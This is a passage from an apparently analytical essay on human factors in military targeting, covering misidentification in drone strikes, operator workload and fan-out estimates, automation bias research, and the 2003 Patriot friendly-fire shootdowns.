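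Image analysts in Florida, whom the crew called screeners, watched the same video. They could not speak to the soldiers directly, so they sent their observations to the crew in Nevada, which radioed its own version to the soldiers. CNA found that the analysts' descriptions often differed from the crew's and were less aggressive overall.

*Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (Los Angeles Times, 2011), a military transcript the newspaper obtained, shows a crew treating possible rifles and possible children differently. When the pilot wondered whether a man had a rifle, the camera operator said it might only be a warm spot where someone had been sitting. The pilot replied that he had been hoping to make out a rifle. When the screeners reported at least one child, the camera operator doubted that children would be out at that hour, and the crew complained that the screeners were quick to call out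 children but not rifles. In the crew's later exchanges with the ground, the children were described as adolescents. The controller with the ground force answered that a twelve- or thirteen-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous.

So the crew required more evidence to identify a child than to identify a rifle. In signal-detection terms, it had a loose threshold for weapons and a strict one for children, and both made an attack more likely. The camera made this easier, because a warm patch a few pixels across can be interpreted either way.

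Accounts differ on what the soldiers knew. According to CNA, they were unaware that the analysts had reported children. The Los Angeles Times' *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan*, an article about a later strike, reports that both the Predator pilot and the Army captain who called in the attack disregarded the analysts' warnings. The change of wording from "children" to "adolescents" may explain the difference, since an officer who heard "adolescents" would have received a warning without learning that the analysts had reported children.

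The crew perceived vehicles, men and indistinct objects, understood them as an armed force, and predicted an attack on the team. The screeners perceived more, but their correction had to reach the ground commander through the crew it contradicted. A shared log in the interface would address this directly by showing the commander each observation in the screeners' own words, with the time and how sure they were. A direct voice link would do the same but leave a less permanent record. Neither would guarantee a better decision, but with either one the commander would have learned that two groups watching the same video disagreed.

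The helicopter pilots had already fired when they saw people in brightly coloured clothing, which Afghan women often wear, running from the vehicles, and they stopped the attack. The pilots were closer to the convoy and had not spent the morning forming a theory about it.

### The Kabul strike, August 2021

On 29 August 2021 an American drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in a courtyard in Kabul, killing ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. Three days earlier a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport, where the United States was finishing its evacuation. Intelligence reports warned of another attack, this one involving a white Corolla.

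That description fits one of the most common cars in Afghanistan. American forces nevertheless followed Ahmadi for about eight hours. They thought he was preparing for a bombing when he made stops and when he and his colleagues loaded containers into the car. New York Times reporters later used security-camera footage from his office to show that he was filling containers with water. As in the worked example, the video showed many actions that would fit either a bomber or an aid worker on errands, and few that would distinguish them.

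Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and reported his findings that November. He blamed execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns, and found no violation of the law of war. He also found that the video showed a child at the site about two minutes before the launch, but said the child was easy to miss for anyone not specifically looking.

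The crew and its commanders accurately perceived most of what Ahmadi did that day, including his car, his stops and the containers, but they misinterpreted it and predicted an attack on the airport. Because they expected a bomber, they also had no reason to expect a family to be waiting for him, as one is likely to be when a man comes home from work. Relatives said that the children ran out to meet the car.

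A sharper camera would not have helped much, since no camera can tell water from explosives inside a closed container. Said recommended placing someone with the strike team to question its conclusions. The display could help that person by listing the evidence for and against those conclusions, as the Navy's prototype did. In this case, the list would have had to include the possibility that the containers held something harmless. A second viewer who had not heard the briefing could also have watched the last few minutes of video and counted the people. That would have taken time, and the commanders believed they had very little.

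### How often misidentification kills civilians

CNA found that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties US forces inflicted in Afghanistan. In these cases the forces hit what they aimed at but were wrong about what it was. Bystanders hit in attacks on real military targets made up no larger a share.

The figure covers every kind of American force, so it is not a rate for drones or weapons fired through a screen. Some of CNA's examples involve soldiers looking at nearby ground. In Kunar province in 2011, soldiers who had come under attack every day for a week saw four people moving on a ridge, one with what looked like a weapon on their back. They were girls aged 6 to 17 cutting grass with metal sickles. They had taken off their headscarves to carry the grass, so the soldiers took them for men. The resulting attack killed one girl and wounded the others.

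Friendly fire can also result from crews misreading what they see. It caused 19 of the 109 American casualties in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, or 17%, including one pilot killed by a Patriot missile. In the same war, two American pilots near Basra saw orange on a column of vehicles and wondered whether it was the panels that mark friendly forces. Their controller wrongly told them that no friendly vehicles were near. They decided that the orange objects were rockets, the kind of target they expected, and attacked a British unit, killing one soldier.

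### Does blaming the display excuse the commanders?

A common objection is that focusing on readouts and labels draws attention away from commanders who put crews under pressure, intelligence that shaped what they expected to see, and rules that let them fire on a suspicion. Crews misread people and vehicles from cockpits and hillsides as well as on screens, which supports this objection.

In all three cases, the crew had received warnings of an attack. American commanders in the Gulf were working under rules that the government had revised after an Iraqi aircraft hit the USS Stark in 1987, and these stressed that a captain need not wait for an enemy to shoot first. According to ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014), the ship was also pursuing Iranian gunboats inside Iranian waters, so the battle that distracted its captain was partly a result of his own side's choices.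 In Uruzgan, according to DVIDS, the US military's media service, command posts failed to give the ground commander the evidence that the vehicles were not hostile. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)* recounts that the crew of an AC-130 gunship supporting the team also warned at 5:31 that morning that they had fuel for about five more minutes, which was a reason to decide quickly that had nothing to do with the convoy.

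The official reports also give grounds for suspicion, because the military was investigating itself. An institution can redesign a readout much more easily than it can admit that it sent a ship to the wrong place. Fogarty recommended changes to the screens but no disciplinary action and no change to the rules of engagement. A general issued a letter of censure to the air-defence adviser, but the Secretary of Defense had it withdrawn. The Pentagon disciplined nobody after Kabul, though the American commander in Afghanistan did punish six officers after Uruzgan.

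The strongest evidence about remedies also supports this. From 2009, American and allied forces in Afghanistan changed their guidance, planning and training. They positioned forces to reduce the need for heavy weapons, and spent longer learning what normal life in an area looked like before anyone had to judge what was abnormal. CNA reports that civilian casualties fell, with no apparent harm to the missions. These changes mostly addressed expectations rather than displays. They did not prevent the Uruzgan strike, which happened after they had begun, and the figures don't separate the effects of each change.

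But the objection goes too far if it treats the display as irrelevant. Blaming the operator was easier in 1988. Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* reported, from leaks, that overwrought sailors were at fault, while a study of the readouts explains how capable sailors could make that mistake. The display is also partly a command decision, since somebody chose to leave altitude off the screens the captain would be watching.

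In the Vincennes inquiry, two senior officers disagreed over how much the false report of a descent mattered. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued in his endorsement that it probably was not decisive, because the aircraft could still have attacked from its true height and the crew would have treated it as "unidentified assumed hostile" even without the F-14 label. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal".

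The captain's conduct favours Crist. With the aircraft 28 miles away, he told his superiors he intended to fire at 20 miles unless it turned back, and they agreed. The aircraft did not turn back, but at 20 miles he held his fire because the ship had detected no radar signals from it. He was still weighing evidence. The pressure, the intelligence and the rules were the same two minutes later, and one of the main changes before he turned the key was a report that the aircraft was diving.

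## Attention and workload when one person supervises automated weapons

The captain of the Vincennes was fighting gunboats when he had to decide whether the airliner was a threat, and he relied on others to watch it. One person supervising several automated weapons has to divide attention like this constantly.

### From steering to supervising

In supervisory control, a computer runs the machine and a person occasionally steps in to instruct or correct it. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007), in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, divide the control of a drone into nested loops. The innermost loop keeps the aircraft flying steadily. The navigation loop around it keeps the aircraft on its route and away from threats, and the outermost loop, the mission loop, covers where the sensors point and what the weapons target. An operator who has to fly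 the aircraft by hand has little attention left for the mission.

Software that runs the inner control loops frees the operator's attention, but the operator no longer makes the steady small corrections that keep a pilot aware of what the aircraft is doing. A supervisor may have nothing to do for an hour and then have to make decisions about three drones in the same minute.

According to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating drone operations, US civil rules still limit a person without a waiver to one small drone at a time. In field studies for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, one person supervised 100 robots of several kinds, but the supervisor's measured workload repeatedly exceeded the overload threshold.

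### Attention over a long watch

People get worse at spotting rare events the longer they watch for them. Norman Mackworth noticed this in radar operators during the Second World War, and psychologists call it the vigilance decrement. In *The vigilance decrement*, Klein and Feltmate (2025) describe how researchers began using signal detection theory in the early 1960s to study what declines. An operator who spots 90% of threats at the start of a shift and 70% at the end may have become more reluctant to report threats or worse at telling them from non-threats. If the false-alarm rate has fallen from 10% to about 2%, only the operator's threshold for reporting a threat has changed. If it is still 10%, the operator's sensitivity (d′) has dropped from about 2.56 to about 1.8.

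Many experiments cannot make this distinction. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) point out in *Beyond detection rate* that some common laboratory tasks produce too few false alarms to calculate either quantity reliably. Researchers still dispute the cause of the decline after 75 years, as Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) note in *Advances in vigilance research*. According to one group of theories, sustained watching is demanding and wears people out.

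The harm from the decline depends on what the operator is watching for. A supervisor with veto control watches for the machine's mistakes, and the weapon fires if the supervisor misses one. If the supervisor's detection rate falls from 90% to 70%, the share of mistakes that get through triples from 10% to 30%.

Signals to senses other than sight may help operators. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), people monitored self-driving ground and air vehicles for hazards. Touch signals, alone or with visual ones, raised self-rated awareness without adding workload. Self-ratings are a weak measure of awareness.

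### Too little work and too much

Operators usually perform best at a moderate workload. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, a US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory report by Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, describes performance falling when workload is too low or too high. Operators with too little to do become bored and their attention lapses, and those with too much can't keep up. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time.

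Average workload can hide both idleness and overload. An operator who is idle for 50 minutes and overwhelmed for 10 is busy for only 17% of the hour, which looks like a comfortable workload.

Switching between drones also takes effort. The operator has to recall what the next drone was doing and why it needs help, then match its camera picture to the map. *FleetScape* reports that operators must also mentally rotate the view to work out which way a command will move the drone. Cummings and Mitchell call the time this takes cognitive reorientation. They could not measure it because their software recorded when a person selected a drone but not when that person understood its situation again.

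### Estimating how many drones one person can supervise

Fan-out is the usual estimate of how many drones one operator can supervise, and Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* gave an early version of it for robots. The common form uses neglect time, which is how long a drone can work alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and interaction time, which is how long the operator takes to put it right.

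number of drones = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose an armed drone can patrol for 400 seconds before it needs attention, and the operator then needs 80 seconds to deal with it. While that drone patrols, the operator has time to deal with five others (400 ÷ 80), so one person can supervise six.

One operator can supervise at most six drones, because six drones at 80 seconds each fill the whole 480-second cycle. Keeping the operator busy less than 70% of the time lowers the limit to four.

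The formula also assumes that the operator turns to each drone as soon as it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell added the time a drone spends waiting, either in a queue while the operator deals with another drone, or because the operator has not noticed the problem:

number of drones = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

| Times counted | Calculation | Drones |
|---|---|---|
| 80 s of interaction | 400 / 80 + 1 | 6 |
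| Plus 20 s in a queue | 400 / 100 + 1 | 5 |
| Plus 100 s unnoticed | 400 / 200 + 1 | 3 |

Two minutes of waiting halves the estimate. The revised formula is still rough and errs on the low side, because it counts the time a drone waits in a queue as operator time, although the operator is then working on another drone and the formula already includes that work. Queues also grow with the number of drones, so a wait measured with four may not hold for eight. The older formula's estimates are too high. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025), a dissertation, attributes this partly to the formula's use of neglect time, a measure that mixes what a robot can do alone with how people behave.

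In the simulation experiments that Cummings, Bruni and colleagues compared, one person handled between 1 and 12 vehicles. People handled 4 or 5 when software did some of the navigation and they approved the mission decisions, and between 8 and 12 in studies where software did most or all of the navigation. The researchers link this jump to veto control, in which the machine acts unless someone objects, but by their own classification the people who handled 12 cruise missiles still approved mission decisions. Automated navigation therefore seems to have mattered more than veto control. The comparison is loose, since the researchers assigned the levels of automation afterwards to studies with other purposes. They also report a model of drones attacking air defences in which the best number was two to four and performance fell significantly beyond about five.

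### What people did with four drones

The experiment with four simulated drones described earlier also measured waiting. Each participant used one version of the software in a quieter half-hour session, with 7 unexpected events, and a busier one with 13:

| Version | What the software did | Level of automation, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Listed the schedule as a table of text | 1 |
| Passive | Drew the schedule as a coloured timeline | 2 |
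| Active | Added warnings of busy periods and suggested changes | 4 |
| Super-active | Drew the timeline, then armed and fired unless vetoed | 6 |

Cummings and Mitchell found that a drone waited an average of 82 seconds while the operator dealt with it, 35 seconds in a queue, and 264 seconds when the operator had not noticed that it needed help. Waits caused by unnoticed problems made up 63% of all waiting time in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one. In the busier session, including the waits lowered the estimated number of drones one person could control by 36% to 67%, depending on the version of the system. The smallest reduction was for the veto version, which did the arming and firing itself.

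In the busier session, the active version, which was designed to ease the workload, gave the worst scores. Cummings and Mitchell explain in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* that participants became absorbed in smoothing out future busy periods, kept asking headquarters to delay strikes, and neglected drones that needed immediate help. Warnings about the next five minutes were much more reliable than warnings about 10 to 15 minutes ahead, but the display showed both in the same way, and participants under stress treated them as equally reliable.

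Participants coped with overload in two ways. One participant concentrated on two drones at a time and missed three targets. Another tried to manage all four, left one circling for nearly five minutes before noticing, missed six targets and sent a drone through a danger area. Choosing which drones to ignore worked better, though in a real attack an ignored drone might be the one about to hit a bystander.

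### Losing track and taking over

An operator's situational awareness can fall when software takes over the work. Someone who steers a drone learns where it is by steering it, but someone who supervises it has to look, and may have no reason to until something goes wrong.

The four-drone experiment had mixed results. People using the veto version understood the current situation best, probably because they had less to do and more time to watch, but they were no better at predicting what would happen next. They also destroyed some targets that had been cancelled, which Cummings and Mitchell interpret as a possible sign of automation bias, though the differences between versions were too small to give more than a hint of it.

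Taking over from software is hard because it often becomes necessary when the situation is unusual. The operator must notice the problem and work out what the software was doing before deciding. In the earlier example of a ten-second veto window, a quick check took 6 seconds. If the operator first needs 5 seconds to switch from another drone, even a quick check takes 11 seconds, so the operator finishes no checks and the weapon fires at every proposed target.

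Software can also take control without the operator's consent. Vogl and colleagues review earlier experiments in which these forced handovers reduced awareness and slowed responses. They also cite the counterargument that a forced handover can be a vital safeguard if the operator is incapacitated or slow to respond.

### Two Army experiments with pilots

The US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory tested how pilots share work with software in two recent experiments, published as reports 2026-01 and 2026-02. Both used a desktop simulation with four simultaneous tasks, none of which involved firing a weapon: responding to warning lights, answering radio calls, keeping a moving circle on a target with a joystick, and managing fuel.

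Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) tested 17 active-duty aviators in four trials of about five minutes (*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, report 2026-01). Software could take over any task and was about 70% reliable in half the trials and 90% in the other half. Pilots could switch it on themselves or accept a prompt that appeared when their performance slipped.

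Each 10% increase in the use of automation was associated with a score about one point higher, but the pilots did not feel their workload fall, possibly because they still felt they had to check the software. They used it about as much at 70% reliability as at 90%, although it was wrong about three times as often at 70%, perhaps because five minutes was too short to learn the difference. How much the pilots said they trusted the software, before or after a trial, did not predict how much they used it, but they accepted more prompts when their workload was high. A commander who asks crews whether they trust a decision aid may therefore learn little about how they will use it when they are busy.

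Report 2026-02, by Vogl and colleagues, tested adaptive automation, which takes over tasks or hands them back depending on how busy the operator is. Twenty-four Army aviators each flew four ten-minute sessions with software that performed at about 80% on most tasks. The software estimated workload from a model of the tasks under way. In the voluntary sessions, it suggested a handover and the pilot decided. In the forced sessions, it switched tasks itself and the pilot could not overrule it. In half the sessions of each kind, an extra panel showed the workload estimate and the thresholds that triggered a switch. The experimenters froze the simulation to test the pilots' awareness, as in SAGAT.

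| Average result | No panel, forced | No panel, voluntary | Panel, forced | Panel, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Multitasking efficiency (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Self-rated workload (0 to 100) | 61 | 62 | 62 | 60 |
| Viewing time on the fuel task while automated | 18% | 12% | 33% | 14% |

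Pilots understood the situation better when they handed tasks to the software themselves. Part of that gain may come from the test, because one question asked which tasks the software had taken over, and that would be easy for pilots who had pressed the switches. Pilots also spent less time watching the automated fuel task when handovers were voluntary, which Vogl and colleagues count as a sign of trust. With software that performs at about 80%, it could equally be complacency, meaning that pilots checked too rarely.

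Vogl and colleagues conclude that the panel raised workload and weakened projection, and they recommend hiding it in demanding phases of flight, but their own averages mostly point the other way. With the panel, pilots multitasked more efficiently, scored better on projection, and rated their workload about the same. Only comprehension was better without it. Unless the published table contains an error, the data do not support the recommendation, and nobody should use it to justify hiding a weapon's reasoning from its operator.

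### From flying tasks to firing decisions

Queues and the effects of switching between tasks should carry over to weapons, because they arise whenever one person handles several demands in turn. It is more worrying that the pilots accepted prompts more readily under high workload, since a weapon that needs approval also prompts a busy person. But the pilots were only handing over a routine task, and people may be more careful when accepting a prompt means killing someone.

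The benefits of automation carry over less well to firing decisions. In the simulation, a light was either on or off, and a pilot could see a drifting circle and correct it. A firing decision often rests on ambiguous evidence and cannot be undone, and the operator may never learn it was wrong. The awareness scores are also a weak guide. One projection question asked how many seconds remained until the next workload prompt, which is much easier to predict than where a minibus will be when a missile lands.

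Estimates of how many drones one person can supervise can mislead, because they mostly measure how much flying and scheduling that person can oversee. If each decision to fire takes two minutes of study, an operator who stays under 70% busy can make 21 such decisions an hour, whether supervising 3 drones or 100. With 100 drones, that is one decision per drone every 4.8 hours. If the drones find more than 21 possible targets an hour between them, the operator falls behind. Cummings and Mitchell thought that higher levels of automation might suit reconnaissance, but that veto control might not be acceptable for releasing weapons, even though it can improve overall performance.

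## Automation bias and the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

An operator who supervises several machines can't check everything they report and has to trust some of it, which is often sensible. This trust becomes automation bias when the operator follows a machine's output, or assumes all is well because it gives no alert, without adequately checking evidence to the contrary. The standard example in weapons comes from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American crews of the Patriot air-defence system shot down two allied aircraft after their computers reported enemy missiles. Whether those crews showed automation bias is less clear than the usual accounts suggest.

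### Bias, complacency and justified reliance

Automation bias produces two kinds of mistake. A commission error is acting on a machine's wrong advice, such as firing at a tractor because the software labelled it a rocket launcher. An omission error is failing to act because the machine raised no alert, such as overlooking a launcher in the middle of the picture because the software drew no box round it.

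Complacency means checking an automated system too rarely because it usually works, whereas automation bias concerns the operator's decisions. A complacent operator may do no harm for years if the machine happens to be right. An operator who checks carefully can still show automation bias by explaining away contradicting evidence.

An operator is justified in relying on a machine that is more likely to be right than they are, even though they will sometimes follow it when it is wrong. One bad outcome therefore can't show that the operator was biased. An investigator also needs to know what contradicting evidence was available to the operator and how long it would have taken to examine.

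### When the machine should win a disagreement

Suppose an operator working alone can tell threats from non-threats 72% of the time. A decision aid gives a second opinion on each object, and its errors are independent of the operator's. If threats and non-threats are equally common, and neither the operator nor the aid is biased towards one answer, 1,000 cases divide as follows.

| Who is right | Aid right 90% of the time | Aid right 60% of the time |
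|---|---|---|
| Both | 648 | 432 |
| Only the aid | 252 | 168 |
| Only the operator | 72 | 288 |
| Neither | 28 | 112 |

The operator and the better aid disagree in 324 cases, and the aid is right in 252 of them, or 78%, so the operator should defer to it. With the poorer aid they disagree in 456 cases and the aid is right in 168, or 37%, so the operator should keep to their own judgment. Deferring becomes the better choice once the aid is more accurate than the operator, who is right 72% of the time.

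An operator who always defers to the more accurate aid raises their accuracy from 72% to 90%, but gives up a correct answer in 72 of the 1,000 cases. Always deferring is the best available policy, but an inquiry into any one of those 72 cases would find an operator who was right and switched to the machine's wrong answer, which looks like automation bias.

The calculation assumes that the aid and the operator make mistakes independently, which they won't if both are looking at the same blurred image. Even with a clear image, agreement loses its value if the operator reads the aid's answer first and adopts it. In this example, two independent judgements that agree are right in 648 cases out of 676, or 96%, whereas an operator who copies the aid always agrees with it and is right 90% of the time.

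Copying the aid also makes it harder for an operator with time to re-examine some objects to choose which ones. The best ones to start with are those where the operator and the aid disagree, because the better aid is wrong in 22% of those cases and in only 4% of the cases where they agree. An operator who never forms a separate view has no disagreements to check, and so has no sign of which of the 1,000 cases contain the aid's 100 mistakes.

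### Why people stop checking

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed decades of experiments and explained both complacency and automation bias by how people allocate attention. An operator with several tasks has to neglect some, and the obvious choice is a task that a machine appears to be handling. When nothing goes wrong, the operator feels justified in checking even less next time. After noticing a failure, the operator goes back to checking for a while.

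A failure that nobody notices increases the operator's trust in the system, because it looks like a success. If a crew fires on a mislabelled truck and never learns that it was carrying pipes, they will count the strike as another time the label was right.

Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in both experts and novices, and concluded that neither practice nor instructions to be careful reliably prevent them. In some experiments, people followed an automated aid even after calling up readings that contradicted it, apparently without taking in what they had seen.

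Checking also takes time, and the time needed to find each mistake rises as the aid improves. If a check takes 30 seconds and the aid is wrong once in 10 cases, the operator finds an error every five minutes on average. If the aid is wrong once in 1,000 cases, finding an error takes more than eight hours on average. An operator could check carefully for a whole shift, find nothing, and reasonably doubt that checking is worthwhile.

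A more accurate aid can make the operator and machine safer as a pair even if the operator checks it less often. If the aid is wrong in 10% of cases and the operator checks 80% of cases, two errors in every 100 cases get through. If the aid is wrong in 1% of cases and the operator checks only 10%, about 0.9 get through, although the operator now misses nine errors out of ten. But if the aid's error rate falls only to 3% and the operator stops checking altogether, three errors get through, one more than with the less accurate aid.

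### Missed events and wrong advice in a simulated cockpit

The best-known experiment on automation bias used a simulated flight task. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had some students monitor the instruments unaided, while others also had a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable, but it sometimes failed to report an event or recommended the wrong action. The instruments were always correct and in view.

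Cummings gives the main figures in a later review. When the computer raised no alert, students using it missed 41% of events, while unaided students missed 3%. When the computer gave wrong advice, students followed it 65% of the time, even though their training and the instruments contradicted it.

The figures for missed events are the stronger evidence, because the comparison with unaided students shows that the events were easy to spot and that the computer made people worse at spotting them. The 65% has no such comparison, since the unaided students had no advice to follow. Still, a reliable instrument on the same display showed the right answer and could be read at a glance. The participants were students in a simulator with no lives at stake, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a weapon crew would make the same errors.

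### Ranked advice for redirecting missiles

An experiment closer to weapons was about a planned version of the Tomahawk cruise missile that an operator could redirect in flight. The US Navy expected that a single strike might put 128 missiles in the air, and that new targets would appear while they were on the way. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain wanted to know whether software should recommend which missile to divert.

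Sixty-four engineering students tested paper mock-ups of the display after about an hour and a half of training. Each student saw a grid of missiles and targets and circled the missile that should go to a new target, while a classmate timed the decision with a stopwatch. Every student did this twice, once with only the grid and once with a ranking of three candidate missiles, shown by circles shaded from white for a poor fit to black for the best. For half the students, separate intelligence that the software could not take into account made the recommended missile the wrong choice.

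Students decided faster with the ranking (p < .001), whether or not it was correct. They were not significantly more accurate overall (p = .222), and they made more mistakes when the ranking was wrong than when it was right (p = .024).

The last result is weaker than its p-value would normally indicate. Cummings and Guerlain used a test meant for paired answers, but by their own description each student saw the ranking only once, so the answers to right and wrong rankings came from different people. The students with the wrong ranking also had an extra piece of intelligence to absorb, which may have made their problem harder. Cummings and Guerlain accept that the test does not establish cause and effect. They cite an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder that, unlike theirs, included an unaided group for comparison. Pilots given airline-style advice on icing did better than unaided pilots when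 the advice was correct and worse when it was wrong.

Cummings and Guerlain dropped the ranking from the next prototype. The software would still find every missile with enough fuel and the right warhead, and show how long the operator had to divert it, but the operator would choose among them without a recommendation. On the ten-step scale, the search is at level 7 and the choice is at level 1. This spares the operator the tedious search, but omission errors are still possible because the operator is unlikely to think of a missile that the software wrongly leaves off the grid.

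### Aids that miss things and aids that raise false alarms

People respond differently to an automated aid that misses things than to one that raises false alarms, even when both are 70% accurate. In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) had 68 people monitor simulated drones with the help of a collision warning. The experiment compared a perfect aid with three that were right 70% of the time, one prone to false alarms and another to misses, according to *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust* (Yamani, 2025), a presentation by one of the researchers.

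The researchers measured compliance, which is going along with the aid's warnings, and reliance, which is taking its silence to mean there is no danger. People complied more with the aid that tended to miss collisions and relied more on the one that tended to raise false alarms.

A simple case shows that this is sensible. Suppose 100 drones approach, 50 of them on a collision course, and each aid makes 30 mistakes, all of one kind.

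| Aid | Warnings | Wrong warnings | Silences | Wrong silences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes only misses | 20 | 0 | 80 | 30 |
| Makes only false alarms | 80 | 30 | 20 | 0 |

The aid that only misses things never gives a false alarm, so people should obey its warnings and keep looking for themselves when it is silent. With the other aid, they should trust its silence and check its warnings. Jackson and colleagues' participants adjusted in the right direction in both cases, which suggests that people do not follow machines blindly after seeing them fail.

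Their stated trust, however, fell by a similar amount with either kind of error, so a trust questionnaire would not show whether a crew was more likely to act on false alarms or to overlook missed threats. Yamani describes error rates of around 30% as unrealistic. Operators of an aid that errs once in 1,000 cases have few chances to learn which way it errs, and Patriot operators had been practising with a system they believed never made this kind of error.

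### How Patriot came to fire by itself

Patriot tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptor missiles at them from the ground. Its operators sit in a van and, according to MIT Technology Review, see the computers' conclusions as icons on a screen. The system also queries aircraft transponders, a procedure called identification friend or foe (IFF).

Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, which is a form of approval control, and an automatic mode, which is a form of veto control. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the system for more than 35 years, traces the automatic mode's firing logic to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there were few other objects to hit. Patriot operates at much lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly. When the Army first fielded it in 1984,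 its guidance to crews was not to use the automatic mode.

In 1991, Patriot crews faced Iraqi Scud missiles that came in too fast for a person to work through each step, so the Army used the automatic mode. It judged the mode a success and came to rely on it, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. Kahn and colleagues found that by 2002, official guidance described automatic engagement as the default.

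### The Tornado, 23 March 2003

A British Tornado with two men on board was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission. The Register (2004), quoting the British accident summary, gives the time as 23:48 on 22 March, or 02:48 on 23 March, which explains why accounts differ on the date. The aircraft's IFF equipment had probably lost power, though FlightGlobal (2004) reports that it seemed to the crew to be working normally.

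Patriot's computers compared the Tornado's speed, height and angle of descent with stored criteria and classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars such as the battery's own. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, these criteria were very broad because they had to cover missiles from all over the world. The symbol on the operators' screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The crew sent an IFF query and then fired, under rules that allowed them to do so in self-defence, killing both airmen.

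Accounts disagree on how long the crew had to decide. The British inquiry says about one minute. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, an Army Research Laboratory report, says under ten seconds. The Cove gives three minutes from the classification to the aircraft's destruction, which includes the Patriot missile's flight time. The one-minute figure is more credible because the British board investigated this event with the US Army's help, whereas Hawley mentions his figure in passing while discussing ballistic missiles, which are faster. A minute is enough time to ask a question or watch the track a little longer. The British board concluded that if the crew had held its fire, the computers would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

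It is not entirely clear which mode Patriot was in during each shootdown. The British account describes a crew deciding to fire. Kahn and colleagues say that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the shot, but they do not say which incidents. Reports that the battery was operating "autonomously" add to the confusion. Here the word means that the battery was working without links to other units, and does not indicate who decided to fire.

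### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted an additional check before any launch. According to Hawley's 2017 account, they ordered units to put their launchers on standby, which let the system stay in automatic mode without firing until someone made a launcher ready again.

Two days after the Tornado was shot down, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the F-16's pilot fired a missile that disabled the battery. Nobody was hurt. On 2 April, interference between radars caused a Patriot battery to report an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing several batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the system fired once a launcher was ready.

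The Patriot interceptor carries its own radar, which it switches on as it nears the target. It searched for a ballistic missile, found none, and locked on to a US Navy F/A-18 returning to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died. Hawley doubts the crew knew at the time that they had hit an aircraft. The US Air Force, which controls when Patriot units may fire, then withdrew their permission to fire on their own judgement, even in self-defence. Patriot units launched no more missiles in that war.

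### Two losses in eleven engagements

American Patriot units fired in 11 engagements during the invasion. Nine destroyed ballistic missiles and two (18%) destroyed friendly aircraft. *Machine Failing*, a 2024 article in the Texas National Security Review, counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements because it includes the F-16 incident, in which the aircraft fired on the Patriot.

With only 11 engagements, the 18% is imprecise. An underlying rate anywhere from about 2% to about 50% could plausibly have produced two losses. The figure is the share of Patriot's targets that were friendly, like the share of flagged people who turned out to be unarmed in the earlier worked example. It doesn't measure how often Patriot mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile, which depends on how many aircraft it tracked without incident.

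If friendly aircraft far outnumber real anti-radiation missiles, most of the tracks labeled as missiles can be friendly aircraft even when the computers mislabel very few of them. A crew that knew this would check the track more closely when the missile symbol appeared, but a crew that had seen the symbol only with real missiles in training would learn that it always meant an attack.

### The case for automation bias

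In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory to study the shootdowns. He was worried by what he saw as operators' lack of vigilance and absolute trust in the machine, and he described their job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. Hawley's team concluded that the crews had shown automation bias.

The team attributed the shootdowns largely to the Army's habits. Patriot units had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question, and the Army let them go on believing that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles. Kahn and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by comparing the Army with the Navy, whose Aegis crews learn to make more of the identification decisions themselves. That approach did not prevent the crew of the Vincennes, an Aegis ship, from shooting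 down an airliner.

The two 2003 cases fit the definition of automation bias unevenly. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado followed a wrong label, but automation bias also requires contradicting evidence that the operator could have checked. The students in Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's experiment had accurate instruments in front of them. The Patriot crew had a computer that labelled the aircraft as attacking them, and the lack of a friendly transponder reply even seemed to support that label.

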